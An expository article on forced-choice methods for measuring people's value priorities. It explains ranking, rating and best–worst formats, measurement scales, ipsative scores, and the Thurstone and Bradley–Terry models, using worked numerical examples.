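# Measuring a Person's Values by Forced Choice: Methods, Reliability, and Values That Are Uncertain or Unstable

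## What does it mean to put a person's values in order and give them numbers?

Researchers use forced-choice measurement of values to find out what matters most to a person. They ask the person to pick one of two or more alternatives, repeat the question with other alternatives, and turn the answers into a ranking or a set of numbers. The methods come mostly from psychology, economics and decision analysis, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now use them too.

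Suppose Ruth says that honesty, loyalty and comfort all matter to her. She can't use this list to decide what to do when two of them conflict, such as when a friend asks her to back up a false story, or to sit up with him on a night she would rather spend in bed. So a researcher asks her to choose between the values in pairs. She says that honesty matters more to her than loyalty, and that loyalty matters more than comfort. These choices put her values in order, and the researcher can use that order to work out which value should give way in each conflict. If her choices are consistent (not everyone's are), the researcher can also infer, without asking, that she would choose honesty over comfort.

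An order doesn't show how far apart the values are. Ruth might value honesty slightly more than loyalty and loyalty much more than comfort, or honesty much more than loyalty and loyalty slightly more than comfort. Her two answers would be the same in both cases. Numbers can show the size of each gap, but people may also be tempted to add them, average them and say that one value is "twice as important" as another. Whether Ruth's two answers justify this is a separate question.

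Psychologists want such numbers because people's priorities help to explain their attitudes, opinions and actions across very different parts of life, as Shalom Schwartz argues in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*. Decision analysts, who help people choose among complicated options, want them because comparing options pair by pair soon becomes impractical (eighteen options make 153 pairs). With one number per option, ordinary optimisation techniques can find the best, as Bouyssou and Pirlot point out in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*. AI researchers want them because a common way of training a system to do what people want needs a score for the system to raise. A more recent reason is that they want to know whether an AI system's own choices form an order.

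### Values and value hierarchies

A value here means a general aim or standard, such as honesty or security, by which a person judges options across many situations. The psychologist Milton Rokeach, a pioneer of measuring values, defined a value in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), as quoted in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, or one end state of life, is preferable to its opposite. A value system ranks these beliefs by relative importance. Researchers learn much more from comparing different values than from comparing a value with its opposite, because hardly anyone will say that they prefer dishonesty to honesty.

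Schwartz keeps most of this. He describes values as beliefs that are closely linked to feeling, refer to desirable goals, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and apply beyond particular situations. That last feature separates a value from an attitude. Honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics and with strangers, while an opinion about fuel tax concerns only fuel tax. Unlike Rokeach, Schwartz finds no good reason to count ways of behaving as values in their own right. This disagreement makes little difference to measurement, since Ruth can weigh honesty against comfort whether honesty is a goal or a way of behaving.

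A value hierarchy is one person's values arranged from most to least important. Researchers care about the order because most actions serve some values at the expense of others. In Schwartz's example, going to church may promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence for a person but leave them with less pleasure, independence and excitement. Knowing whether this person ranks tradition above pleasure might help predict whether they will go, more than just knowing that they value both.

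The researcher partly decides how finely to divide the values. Schwartz sorts specific values into ten broad ones. "Honest" and "loyal" both fall under benevolence, his name for concern for the people one is often in contact with, so a single benevolence score would not show Ruth's first choice.

People also may not have a hierarchy of values in mind before someone asks about it. Schwartz (2022) writes that values rarely affect everyday decisions consciously, and that people become aware of them when an action would serve one cherished value and harm another. The political scientist William Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, thinks it very unlikely that most people have a fully worked-out ranking. On his account, they build one from choices between pairs of values. Asking people to choose between values makes sense because it creates the kind of conflict that makes them aware of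 those values. The results still call for some caution, since a few of the comparisons may be new to the person making them.

All of this concerns what a person values, not what is valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry distinguishes a preference, which is a particular person's evaluation, from the claim that one thing is better than another regardless of who is judging. The two have much the same logic, so the mathematics below can't show which of them a set of numbers describes. That depends on how the answers were collected. If Ruth, or nearly everyone, puts honesty above loyalty, the researcher has learned what those people value. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found striking agreement across societies, where people treat honesty as among the most important values and wealth as among those that matter much less. Someone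 could accept every figure in that study and still think that people underrate wealth.

### Forced choice, reliability and validity

A forced choice is a question that a person must answer by picking one of the alternatives, with no option to say "equal" or "cannot say". In other formats, people rate each value separately and give many of them the same rating, especially when every value on the list sounds good.

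Jacoby used a version of the format in a 2006 American internet survey. The values were freedom, equality, economic security, morality and social order, each with a short definition. Respondents saw them three at a time, on ten screens that covered every possible set of three, and marked the most and least important value on each screen. Jacoby told them that all three might seem very important and asked them to choose anyway. The two marks rank all three values on a screen, and each pair of values appears on three screens, so each respondent compares every pair three times.

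That repetition lets us examine reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Of the 812 people who completed all ten screens, nobody gave the same answer all three times for all ten pairs, though 83.5 percent did so for at least five pairs. In Jacoby's model, each answer combines a steady sense of importance with random error, and the error has the most influence when the person finds two values almost equally important. If this is right, some of the inconsistency comes from these near-ties, and better questions would not remove it.

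A measurement is valid to the degree that it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Validity is harder to check for values because there is no equivalent of a true weight to compare the answers with. It also depends on what someone wants to conclude. Ruth's answers may be good evidence of what she believes matters but poor evidence of what she will do when her friend rings. Schwartz gives an example from a well-known four-item question about goals for one's country. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart designed it to separate "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, from "post-materialists". When other researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially, and the direction of the change depended on whether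 inflation or unemployment was the main problem at the time. The answers reflected the state of the economy as well as, or perhaps instead of, the respondents' deep and lasting values.

### Two conditions for an order

Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as important to Ruth as B". Her values form an order, possibly with ties, if the relation meets two conditions:

- Completeness: for any two values A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If both hold, she is indifferent between them.
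- Transitivity: for any three values, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Whether completeness is a reasonable assumption depends on what a preference is. If preferring A just means choosing A, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) entry notes, completeness holds automatically wherever a choice has to be made. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and a person may have no such judgment about some pairs of options. The entry's example is a choice between making two more people literate and letting two more people reach the age of sixty. It is doubtful that everyone has, or ought to have, a view on that. A forced-choice questionnaire gets an answer even from people who have no view, so a complete set of answers is no evidence of a complete set of judgments. Many theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in allowing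 gaps in a person's preferences, provided that the person could fill them in without breaking the other rules, transitivity in particular.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose that a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A and pays a dealer ten cents to swap it for C. She then pays ten cents to swap C for B, and another ten cents to swap B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument depends on the assumptions that money can be combined with the things compared, and that every preferred swap is always worth some loss of money, whatever swaps came before. Both assumptions are plausible for stamps but much less so for honesty and loyalty, which Ruth does not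 buy or sell, so the money pump seems a weaker reason to expect transitivity in values than in purchases.

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a different defence, which carries over better. He argued that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be hard to see what measuring length with a number could mean, and that the same goes for "preferred to". On this view, transitivity is a condition for talking about preference at all. Experiments can test whether people's actual choices are transitive. When Jacoby took each respondent's majority answer for each pair, about 70 percent of respondents had fully transitive choices.

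For any finite set of alternatives, we can give each one a number so that A's number is at least as high as B's exactly when A ≽ B, if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. One way is to give each value the number of values in the set that it is at least as important as, counting itself. Honesty is at least as important to Ruth as all three, so it gets 3. Loyalty gets 2 and comfort gets 1.

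To see why the recipe always works, suppose that A ≽ B. By transitivity, A matches or beats everything that B matches or beats, so A's count is at least as high as B's. Now suppose that A ≽ B fails. By completeness B ≽ A, so B's count includes everything in A's. It also includes B itself, which A's does not, so B's number is strictly higher.

The recipe fails if Ruth chooses honesty over loyalty and loyalty over comfort, but then chooses comfort over honesty. Each value matches or beats itself and one other, so all three get a 2. That represents a three-way tie, but Ruth reported no ties. No other numbers can fit all three choices, because honesty would need a higher number than loyalty, loyalty a higher number than comfort, and comfort a higher number than honesty.

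### What the numbers mean

Suppose Ruth's choices put her three values in a consistent order. The recipe gave them the numbers 3, 2 and 1, but any other numbers in the same order would fit her answers equally well. Here are three other ways to number them.

| Numbering | Honesty | Loyalty | Comfort | Gap, honesty to loyalty | Gap, loyalty to comfort | Honesty ÷ loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
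| Plain | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shifted (plain plus 10) | 14 | 12 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Stretched | 50 | 49 | 1 | 1 | 48 | 1.02 |

All three numberings fit everything Ruth has said. Honesty is twice as important as loyalty in the plain numbering, but two percent ahead in the stretched one. Which gap is wider also depends on the numbering. "Twice as important" therefore comes from the choice of numbers here, rather than from anything Ruth said.

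In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". He sorted scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information.

On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only the order of the items, so any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal, and so is the ranking of Ruth's values from her two answers. The plain, shifted and stretched numberings of her values are therefore interchangeable.

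On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the differences are meaningful as well as the order. The numbers can be changed only by multiplying them all by the same positive constant and adding a constant, x′ = ax + b, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If Ruth's values sat on an interval scale and the plain numbering were correct, the shifted one would be correct too, because in both the gap between honesty and loyalty is double the gap between loyalty and comfort. The stretched numbering would be wrong because it changes that proportion. Ratios of the numbers themselves would still mean nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* entry gives the example that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 140 and 86, and the first is no longer double the second.

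A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length, weight and temperature in kelvins do, and the only change it allows is multiplication by a positive constant. If the plain numbering were correct on a ratio scale, 40, 20 and 10 would be correct too, but the shifted numbering would not. Only on a ratio scale could anyone say that honesty matters twice as much to Ruth as loyalty. To say this, they would need to know what it means for a value not to matter to her at all, and have a way to tell when two ratios of importance are equal.

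The type of scale also limits the arithmetic that can be done with the numbers. Suppose Ruth must choose between an option that is sure to serve loyalty and a coin toss that will serve either honesty or comfort. An analyst compares loyalty's number with the average of the other two. The average is higher in the plain numbering (2.5 to 2) and the shifted one (12.5 to 12), but much lower in the stretched one (25.5 to 49). Such a comparison can reverse if the scale is ordinal, but not if it is interval. Stevens knew that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores. He called the practice illegal, in quotation marks, but admitted that it often led to fruitful results, with an error that grows as the true intervals become more unequal. That is fair, but someone who has only the order cannot tell how unequal the intervals are.

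For length, we can get better numbers by laying rods end to end. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine someone who has compared five rods one against another and has also compared a few pairs laid end to end. The lengths 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 agree with every comparison made, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. But the two sets disagree about a comparison the person hasn't made. In the first set, the second and third rods together are exactly as long as the first and fourth together (35 each), while in the second set they are longer (33 against 32). A standard rod with many perfect copies fixes the lengths, because one can count how many copies, laid end to end, match a given rod.

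Values have no standard unit, and it isn't clear how one could add loyalty to comfort the way lengths are added by laying objects end to end. Stevens thought measurement doesn't require physical addition, only some operation that shows when two intervals, or two ratios, are equal. For values, the main candidates are testing how consistently a person picks one value over another across many repetitions, and testing what gambles or sacrifices they will accept. Both require assumptions that a plain ranking doesn't.

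Even if Ruth's values were measured on an interval scale, her numbers couldn't be compared with anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank three holiday destinations in the same order and accept exactly the same gambles between them, although one would be thrilled with the top choice and the other considers it only the least bad. If Ruth's brother also gets 4 for honesty, 2 for loyalty and 1 for comfort, it doesn't follow that he cares about honesty as much as she does.

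## How do ranking, rating and forced-choice tests elicit values?

A questionnaire can have people rate each value separately or compare values with one another. Early researchers mostly had people rank their values, but rating scales gradually replaced ranking, as Lee, Soutar and Louviere report in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz’s Values*. Forced choice has since returned in formats that are less demanding than a full ranking.

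### Rankings

The *Study of Values*, by Allport, Vernon and Lindzey, measures how prominent six interests are in a personality, relative to one another. The interests are theoretical (discovering truth), economic (usefulness), aesthetic (beauty and harmony), social, political and religious. In a short adaptation of the test, *Values Survey*, people rank possible answers to ordinary questions, such as what a good government should mainly aim at, rather than the interests themselves. The four answers to that question seem to stand for the social interest (more help for the poor, sick and old), the economic (more manufacturing and trade), the religious (higher ethical principles in policy) and the political (power and respect among nations). An interest's score is the sum of its ranks across the questions.

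Answers to indirect questions also depend on a person's other opinions. If a devout person thinks governments should stay out of religion, for example, their ranking of these four answers would reveal little about how much religion matters to them.

Rokeach asked about values by name, using one list of 18 end states and another of 18 ways of behaving. People rank each list from most to least important, and a value's score is its rank. Because they rank the lists separately, they never weigh a way of behaving against an end state, so the survey would have missed Ruth's choice between honesty and comfort. Schwartz objects that the lists leave out important values, such as tradition and power, and are too abstract for people with little schooling. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* reports another criticism, that some items, such as happiness, are emotional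 states rather than goals.

### Ratings and portraits

Schwartz's own survey lists 57 specific values with short explanations, such as "creativity (uniqueness, imagination)", and people rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important), 3 (important) and 6 (very important) to 7 (of supreme importance). People first pick their most important value and rate it. Next they pick the value they are most opposed to and give it −1, or, if they oppose none, give the least important one a 0 or 1. Then they rate the rest. So even this rating survey starts with two forced choices, which give people something to compare the other values with. The score for each of Schwartz's ten broad values is the average rating of the specific values that belong to it.

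Schwartz later designed an easier questionnaire made of short portraits. One portrait, which represents the value of power, describes a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things. People answer "How much like you is this person?" by ticking one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". They aren't told that the questionnaire is about values. Schwartz asks them to compare the portrait with themselves rather than the reverse, because people who start from themselves may think of many traits that the portrait doesn't mention and miss the similarity in values. He simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item, and he estimates that the version with 21 portraits takes five or six minutes.

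People use the rating scale differently on both questionnaires. Suppose Ann rates honesty 6, loyalty 7 and comfort 5, while Ben rates them 4, 3 and 2. Ann may care more about all three, or she may just tend to give higher ratings. Schwartz recommends correcting for this, and one way is to centre the ratings by subtracting each person's average from each of their ratings. Ann's average is 6, so her scores become 0 for honesty, +1 for loyalty and −1 for comfort. Ben's average is 3, so his become +1, 0 and −1.

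Schwartz also has a theoretical reason for centring, which is that most actions serve some values at the expense of others, so he wants to measure how important each value is relative to the rest. That seems right for predicting what one person will do, but centring also discards information. *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz’s value circle…?* (Borg, Hermann and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work showing that a person's average rating is correlated with their optimism, well-being and sense of direction in life. If so, the difference between Ann's and Ben's averages may at least partly reflect a real difference between them.

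### Best–worst scaling and paired comparisons

In best–worst scaling, people see a few values at a time and mark only the most and the least important. Suppose Ruth sees honesty, loyalty, security and comfort, and marks honesty as most important and comfort as least. Four values make six pairs, and her two marks settle five of them:

- honesty over loyalty
- honesty over security
- honesty over comfort
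- loyalty over comfort
- security over comfort

Only the order of loyalty and security is still unknown. When a person picks the best and worst of n values, the best ranks above the n − 1 others and the worst ranks below the remaining n − 2, so one question gives the order of 2n − 3 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is seven of the ten pairs for five values, but only 17 of 45 for ten values. Researchers therefore ask many questions about a few values each instead of one question about all of them.

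Lee, Soutar and Louviere built such a test for Schwartz's ten values, with three words standing for each value ("successful, capable, ambitious" for achievement). The main version has eleven questions, arranged so that each value appears six times and each pair of values three times. To get a value's score, they take the number of times the person marks it as most important, subtract the number of times the person marks it as least important, and divide that difference by the number of times the value appears. Scores run from −1 to +1. If Ruth marks a value as most important four times out of six and never as least important, its score is 4/6, or 0.67.

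A value may score zero because Ruth never marked it, or because she marked it as most important three times and least important three times. Having no marks is typical of a value in the middle of her order, while having both kinds suggests that the value's importance to her depends on which values it is compared with. Unmarked values are common. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, gave 100 people the same kind of test, and on average they left 2.28 of the ten values unmarked.

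Schwartz later divided his ten values into 19 narrower ones, arranged in a circle where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. The evidence for this 19-value circle depended on a single instrument, a revised portrait questionnaire, so Lee, Sneddon and colleagues created a forced-choice test for it in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as 21 questions with five values each, in which each value appears five times and each pair once. In three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 people, the choices supported the circle, along with a new value, animal welfare. The third study also compared the results with portrait ratings and with people's behaviour, and found that the 19 values were distinct and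 matched across methods. This is good evidence that the circle isn't a by-product of rating scales. Forced choice makes some negative correlations between values unavoidable, but it doesn't determine which values are opposite each other.

The most direct format asks people to choose between every pair of values, but twenty values make 190 pairs, more than most people will tolerate. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2024) turns choices between pairs into scores for individuals and groups. It handles long lists with planned missing data, in which each person answers only some of the questions and a statistical model accounts for the gaps. In a survey experiment about the values of liberal democracy, the comparisons took longer than ratings but were more reliable and had higher construct validity, meaning that the scores related to other measures more as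 theory predicts. Both formats used the same question stems, so wording probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the study was exploratory and covered only one set of values.

### Is it better to rate or to rank?

Ratings are easier to give, they work for longer lists, and people can use them to reject a value outright. Their best-known weakness is that people rate nearly everything as important. Lee and colleagues tested how much this matters by randomly assigning members of an online panel in Western Australia to Schwartz's ratings (202 people) or to the best–worst test (404 people). Benevolence came first and power last in both groups, but the ratings separated the values in between poorly. Self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and nature), conformity and security all averaged 4.36. The best–worst test separated them better, with scores of 0.18 for self-direction,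 0.13 for both universalism and conformity, and 0.06 for security.

The best–worst averages were also spread more evenly around the middle of the scale. Lee and colleagues count this in the method's favour, but it is little reason to prefer the method, because the scoring guarantees it. Each question produces one "most" and one "least", so when all the values appear equally often, a person's scores sum to zero, and even someone who cares deeply about all ten values can't get ten positive scores.

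A better test is whether the scores relate to the right behaviours. Lee and colleagues asked people how often they did twenty things, two for each value, and calculated the 200 correlations between values and behaviours. With raw ratings, 111 were statistically significant, but 86 of those linked a value to a behaviour that belongs to a different value, as one would expect if some people give high numbers to everything. Best–worst scores produced 28 such mismatches, and ratings corrected for each person's average produced 20. On this test, the advantage of forced choice seems to come from measuring values relative to each other, which ratings can also do after this simple correction.

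Iijima, Okumura and colleagues (2020) gave 191 adolescents aged 12 to 15 both a rating version and a paired-comparison version of the same short inventory. The two produced similar rankings and averages. A statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers produced five groups from the ratings, including one that rated every value highly, and ten from the paired comparisons. The researchers interpret this as evidence that paired comparison captures more of the real variety among adolescents, and that response style may affect the ratings. That may be right, but paired comparison couldn't have revealed a group that values everything highly, even if there is one. Some of the extra groups might also reflect arbitrary choices between values that the adolescents found about equally important.

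Some people do seem to value everything highly. When the German sociologist Helmut Klages and his colleagues switched from ranking to rating, they were surprised to find many people who put a high value both on duty and security and on self-fulfilment and social engagement. They called these people "active realists". According to Borg and colleagues, Roßteutscher objected that such people contradict a basic assumption of value theory, that a competent citizen can set clear priorities among conflicting values. A ranking is a poor way to test whether people have clear priorities, since it produces an order for everyone who completes it.

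Merk, Schlotz and Falter (2017), in *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, argue for ranking. They say values are comparative by nature because people use them to weigh options against each other. This is a good reason to ask about relative importance but a weaker reason to ban ties, because a person can weigh two values and find them equally important.

Liang and colleagues' data suggest that ties between values are common. In their best–worst test, which allows ties, ten values typically got only about seven different scores. A full ranking would have forced people to separate the tied values. Some of these ties may not be real. A value that appears six times can get only 13 different scores, so two values that differ slightly in importance to someone may get the same score. Still, people who took the same test twice ordered the values more consistently with best–worst scaling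 than with ranking (an average rank correlation of 0.69 against 0.47), as we would expect if some of the forced distinctions were arbitrary. Those who did best–worst scaling took longer, 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 for those who did the rankings.

### Why the scores can't compare Ann with Ben

Suppose Ann's and Ben's ratings are accurate, and a 6 means the same to both. They now rank the three values, and the researcher gives three points to the first, two to the second and one to the third.

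| | Honesty | Loyalty | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's ratings | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Ben's ratings | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Ann's points | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Ben's points | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Ann cares more about honesty than Ben does, but Ben gets more points for it because honesty is his top value and only her second. The points correctly show the order of each person's values, but not how much either of them cares. If Ben's ratings had been 7, 6 and 5, his points would have been the same, even though he would have cared more about honesty than Ann. Asking twenty such questions instead of one doesn't help. If both answer consistently, Ann gets 40 points for honesty and Ben gets 60, out of 120 each.

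Scores like these are ipsative. *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* defines a measure as ipsative if everyone's scores across all its dimensions sum to the same total. One score can then rise only if another falls. Suppose a friend betrays Ann, and the importance of loyalty to her drops from 7 to 4. Honesty moves up to first place and gets three points instead of two, although she cares about it as much as before. Best–worst scores have the same limitation when all the values appear equally often. So do centred ratings, where Ann's 0 and Ben's +1 for honesty again put them in the wrong order. Raw ratings avoid this only to the extent that Ann and Ben use the scale in the same way.

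The fixed total also distorts the statistics for whole groups. If k scores always sum to the same number, their sum doesn't vary between people. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances between all the pairs. If each score has variance v and the average correlation is r, then

kv + k(k − 1)rv = 0, so r = −1/(k − 1).

With three values the average correlation must be −0.5, and with seven it must be about −0.17, whatever the people taking the test value. A researcher could easily mistake these negative correlations for a conflict between values. For the same reason, the covariances between the scores and any outside measure must sum to zero. If honesty and loyalty scores both rise with volunteering, comfort scores must fall, even if comfort has nothing to do with volunteering.

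### Recovering comparisons between people

Thurstonian item response models are an attempt to get around this. They apply the Thurstone model, in which each alternative has a score that varies from one choice to the next and the higher score at that moment wins. *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)* sets out the steps. The researcher breaks each ranking, or each choice of "most" and "least", into pairs. For each statement, the model assumes that

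score = average appeal of the statement + loading × strength of the person's trait + random error.

The trait here is how much the person cares about the value that the statement stands for. The loading describes how strongly the statement depends on it. The probability that a person picks statement i, about honesty, over statement k, about loyalty, is then

P(i over k) = Φ[(−t + λᵢ × honesty − λₖ × loyalty) / s],

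where t depends on how appealing the two statements are on average, λᵢ and λₖ are the loadings, and s is the size of the combined random error. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 percent and 1 into 84 percent.

Whether the model can recover how much a person cares depends mainly on the loadings. Suppose Clara has 2 for honesty and 1 for loyalty, while Dan has 1 and 0, so she is one unit above him on both values. They both respond to three different pairs of statements, with t set to 0 and s set to 1.

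| Loading on honesty | Loading on loyalty | Clara picks the honesty statement | Dan picks the honesty statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 93% | 84% |
| 1 | −1 | 99.9% | 84% |

In the first pair, only the difference between honesty and loyalty matters, and it is 1 for both people. Clara's higher level cancels out, and no number of such pairs could reveal it. In the second pair, the loadings are unequal, so part of her higher level does not cancel out. In the third, the loyalty statement is reversed, such as "I make excuses when a friend needs help", so the difference becomes a sum, which is 3 for Clara and 1 for Dan.

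Pairing a reversed statement with a positive one lets someone who wants to look good see at once which to pick, and one of the main reasons to use forced choice is to make this harder. Merk and colleagues add that mixing positive and negative statements makes the task more mentally demanding. But a test without reversed statements estimates people's overall levels less well, especially when the values are positively correlated. People who care more about one value then tend to care more about the others too, so people differ largely in their overall level, which is the part that tends to cancel out.

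Merk and colleagues' questionnaire has both problems. It measures seven broad value systems, such as "Preserving" (traditions), "Achieving" and "Harmonizing" (working closely with others), in the context of work. People see 20 unfinished sentences, such as "I love tasks where I…", and drag seven endings for each into order. All the endings for a given sentence load in the same direction. Half the sentences are about what people dislike, but this doesn't help much, because reversing both loadings in a pair only reverses the difference between them.

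The researchers fitted the model to the answers of 1,217 professionals and students and compared its scores with simple sums of ranks. The average correlation between the seven scores shrank from the expected −0.17 to −0.09. People's averages across the seven scores ranged from −0.80 to 0.85, compared with −0.11 to 0.10 for the simple sums. This spread is necessary for comparing people, but it doesn't show that the model put anyone at the right level. The researchers estimated reliability at between 0.74 and 0.84 by generating artificial answers from the fitted model and checking how well a model of the same kind recovered the scores used to generate them. These figures therefore show how precise the scores would be if the model were correct.

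Evidence from outside the model is mixed. Among 102 students, most scores correlated with the matching values in Schwartz's survey. The correlation was as high as 0.57 for "Sustaining" (concern for society's problems) but only 0.15 for "Preserving". Employees in research and development scored higher on "Understanding" than those in sales or personnel, as the researchers had predicted. Simple sums of ranks might have shown the same difference, since someone who puts theory above everything else at work would score high either way.

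For most people the two methods put the seven value systems in nearly the same order (the median rank correlation was 0.96), but for one person the correlation was as low as 0.29. One reason for such gaps is that the model adjusts for how popular each statement is, so putting a popular statement first counts for less than putting an unpopular one first. This makes sense for comparing people, but it is less clear that it helps someone who wants to know their own priorities, which don't depend on what other people like. The model also assumes that each statement has the same loadings and the same average appeal for everyone, and Merk and colleagues found that samples of fewer than 500 people were too small to estimate these well. Comparing Ruth with Ben on honesty therefore requires answers from hundreds of other people.

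## How are repeated choices turned into distances between values?

Ruth's choices rank honesty above loyalty and loyalty above comfort, but the ranking doesn't show which gap is wider. A researcher can estimate the gaps from how often her answers change when she faces the same choice again. If she picks honesty over loyalty only somewhat more than half the time, but almost never picks comfort over loyalty, then honesty and loyalty are probably close together, with comfort well below them. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone expressed this idea as an equation in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*.

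### Thurstone's law

People often give different answers about the same pair on different occasions. Thurstone inferred that an alternative doesn't always make the same impression on a person. Honesty seems a little more important than usual to Ruth on some days and a little less on others. Her impressions vary around a typical level, S, which is honesty's position on the scale. The standard deviation of her impressions, σ, is honesty's spread, which Thurstone called its "discriminal dispersion". Ruth picks whichever value seems more important at that moment, an assumption shared by the item response models that build on Thurstone's work. She will therefore sometimes pick loyalty even if honesty's typical level is higher.

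Thurstone treated the impressions as normally distributed. For a single person, he regarded this as a definition rather than an assumption, because the scale doesn't exist until someone constructs it, and he spaced it to make the impressions normal. The definition can still fail a test. If a spacing makes Ruth's impressions of honesty normal, it should also make her impressions of loyalty and comfort normal, and it might not.

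The difference between two normally distributed impressions is normally distributed too, if the two vary jointly in the usual way. Its mean is the difference between the typical levels, and its standard deviation is

d = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where r is the correlation between the two variations. Ruth picks honesty (1) over loyalty (2) whenever the difference is above zero, so

P(1 over 2) = Φ[(S₁ − S₂) / d],

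where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Now let x be the number that Φ turns into the observed share of choices. Rearranging gives Thurstone's full law:

S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

The correlation, r, can be positive or negative. In Thurstone's example of judging handwriting, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples, which makes r positive. But an unusually fine sample can make the one next to it look worse, which makes r negative. When r is negative, the same share of choices corresponds to a larger distance.

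The full law has too many unknowns to be of much use. If every pair has its own correlation, each new comparison adds one equation and one more unknown. Even with a single correlation for all pairs, n alternatives have 2n − 1 unknowns, once one alternative's position and spread set the scale's zero and unit. Comparing every pair gives n(n − 1)/2 shares, so at least five alternatives are needed, which give ten shares for nine unknowns. Ruth's three values give only three shares for five unknowns.

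Thurstone therefore worked out simpler versions, and the simplest is Case V. It assumes that all alternatives have the same spread and that their variations are uncorrelated. The square root is then the same for every pair, so it can serve as the unit, and the law shrinks to

S₁ − S₂ = x.

Thurstone used the spread of a single alternative as his unit, which multiplies x by √2, or about 1.41. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) describes Case V as the most popular simplification. Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test.

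### A worked example

Suppose Ruth chooses between the values in each pair many times. She picks honesty over loyalty in 69 percent of choices, loyalty over comfort in 84 percent, and honesty over comfort in 93 percent. The table shows the distances calculated from these shares, using the normal curve for Case V and log-odds for the Bradley–Terry model.

| Pair | Share of choices | Distance, normal curve | Distance, log-odds |
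|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over loyalty | 69% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Loyalty over comfort | 84% | 0.99 | 1.66 |
| Honesty over comfort | 93% | 1.48 | 2.59 |
| Sum of the two smaller distances | | 1.49 | 2.46 |

With the normal curve, the distances are about 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so we can put comfort at 0, loyalty at 1 and honesty at 1.5. The two shorter distances add up to the longest, which is the closest equivalent for values to measuring length by laying rods end to end. They didn't have to add up. If Ruth had picked honesty over comfort only 70 percent of the time, that distance would have been about 0.5, and no three points on a line would have fitted her choices.

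The result also estimates the relative sizes of the gaps, which her order alone could not determine. Numbering the values 4, 2 and 1 made the gap between honesty and loyalty twice the gap between loyalty and comfort. If Case V is right, the first gap is only half the second.

The Bradley–Terry model uses odds instead of the normal curve. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Zermelo described the model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. If honesty has the score s₁ and loyalty s₂, then

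P(1 over 2) = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂), so ln[P / (1 − P)] = s₁ − s₂.

Ruth picks honesty over loyalty 69% of the time. Her odds of picking honesty are therefore 69 to 31, or 2.23 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.23 is 0.80. The ratio measures only how often she picks one value over the other, so it doesn't mean that honesty is 2.23 times as important to her.

Ruth's two smaller log-odds distances don't quite add up to the largest. They sum to 2.46, which corresponds to choosing honesty over comfort 92.1 percent of the time, but she chose it 93 percent of the time. It would take more than 3,000 repetitions of that pair to reliably distinguish such a small difference from chance, even if the other two shares were exact. The example also favours the normal curve, because all three percentages are rounded values from that curve. The mismatch comes from the difference in shape between the logistic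 and normal curves and doesn't indicate that Ruth's choices conflict.

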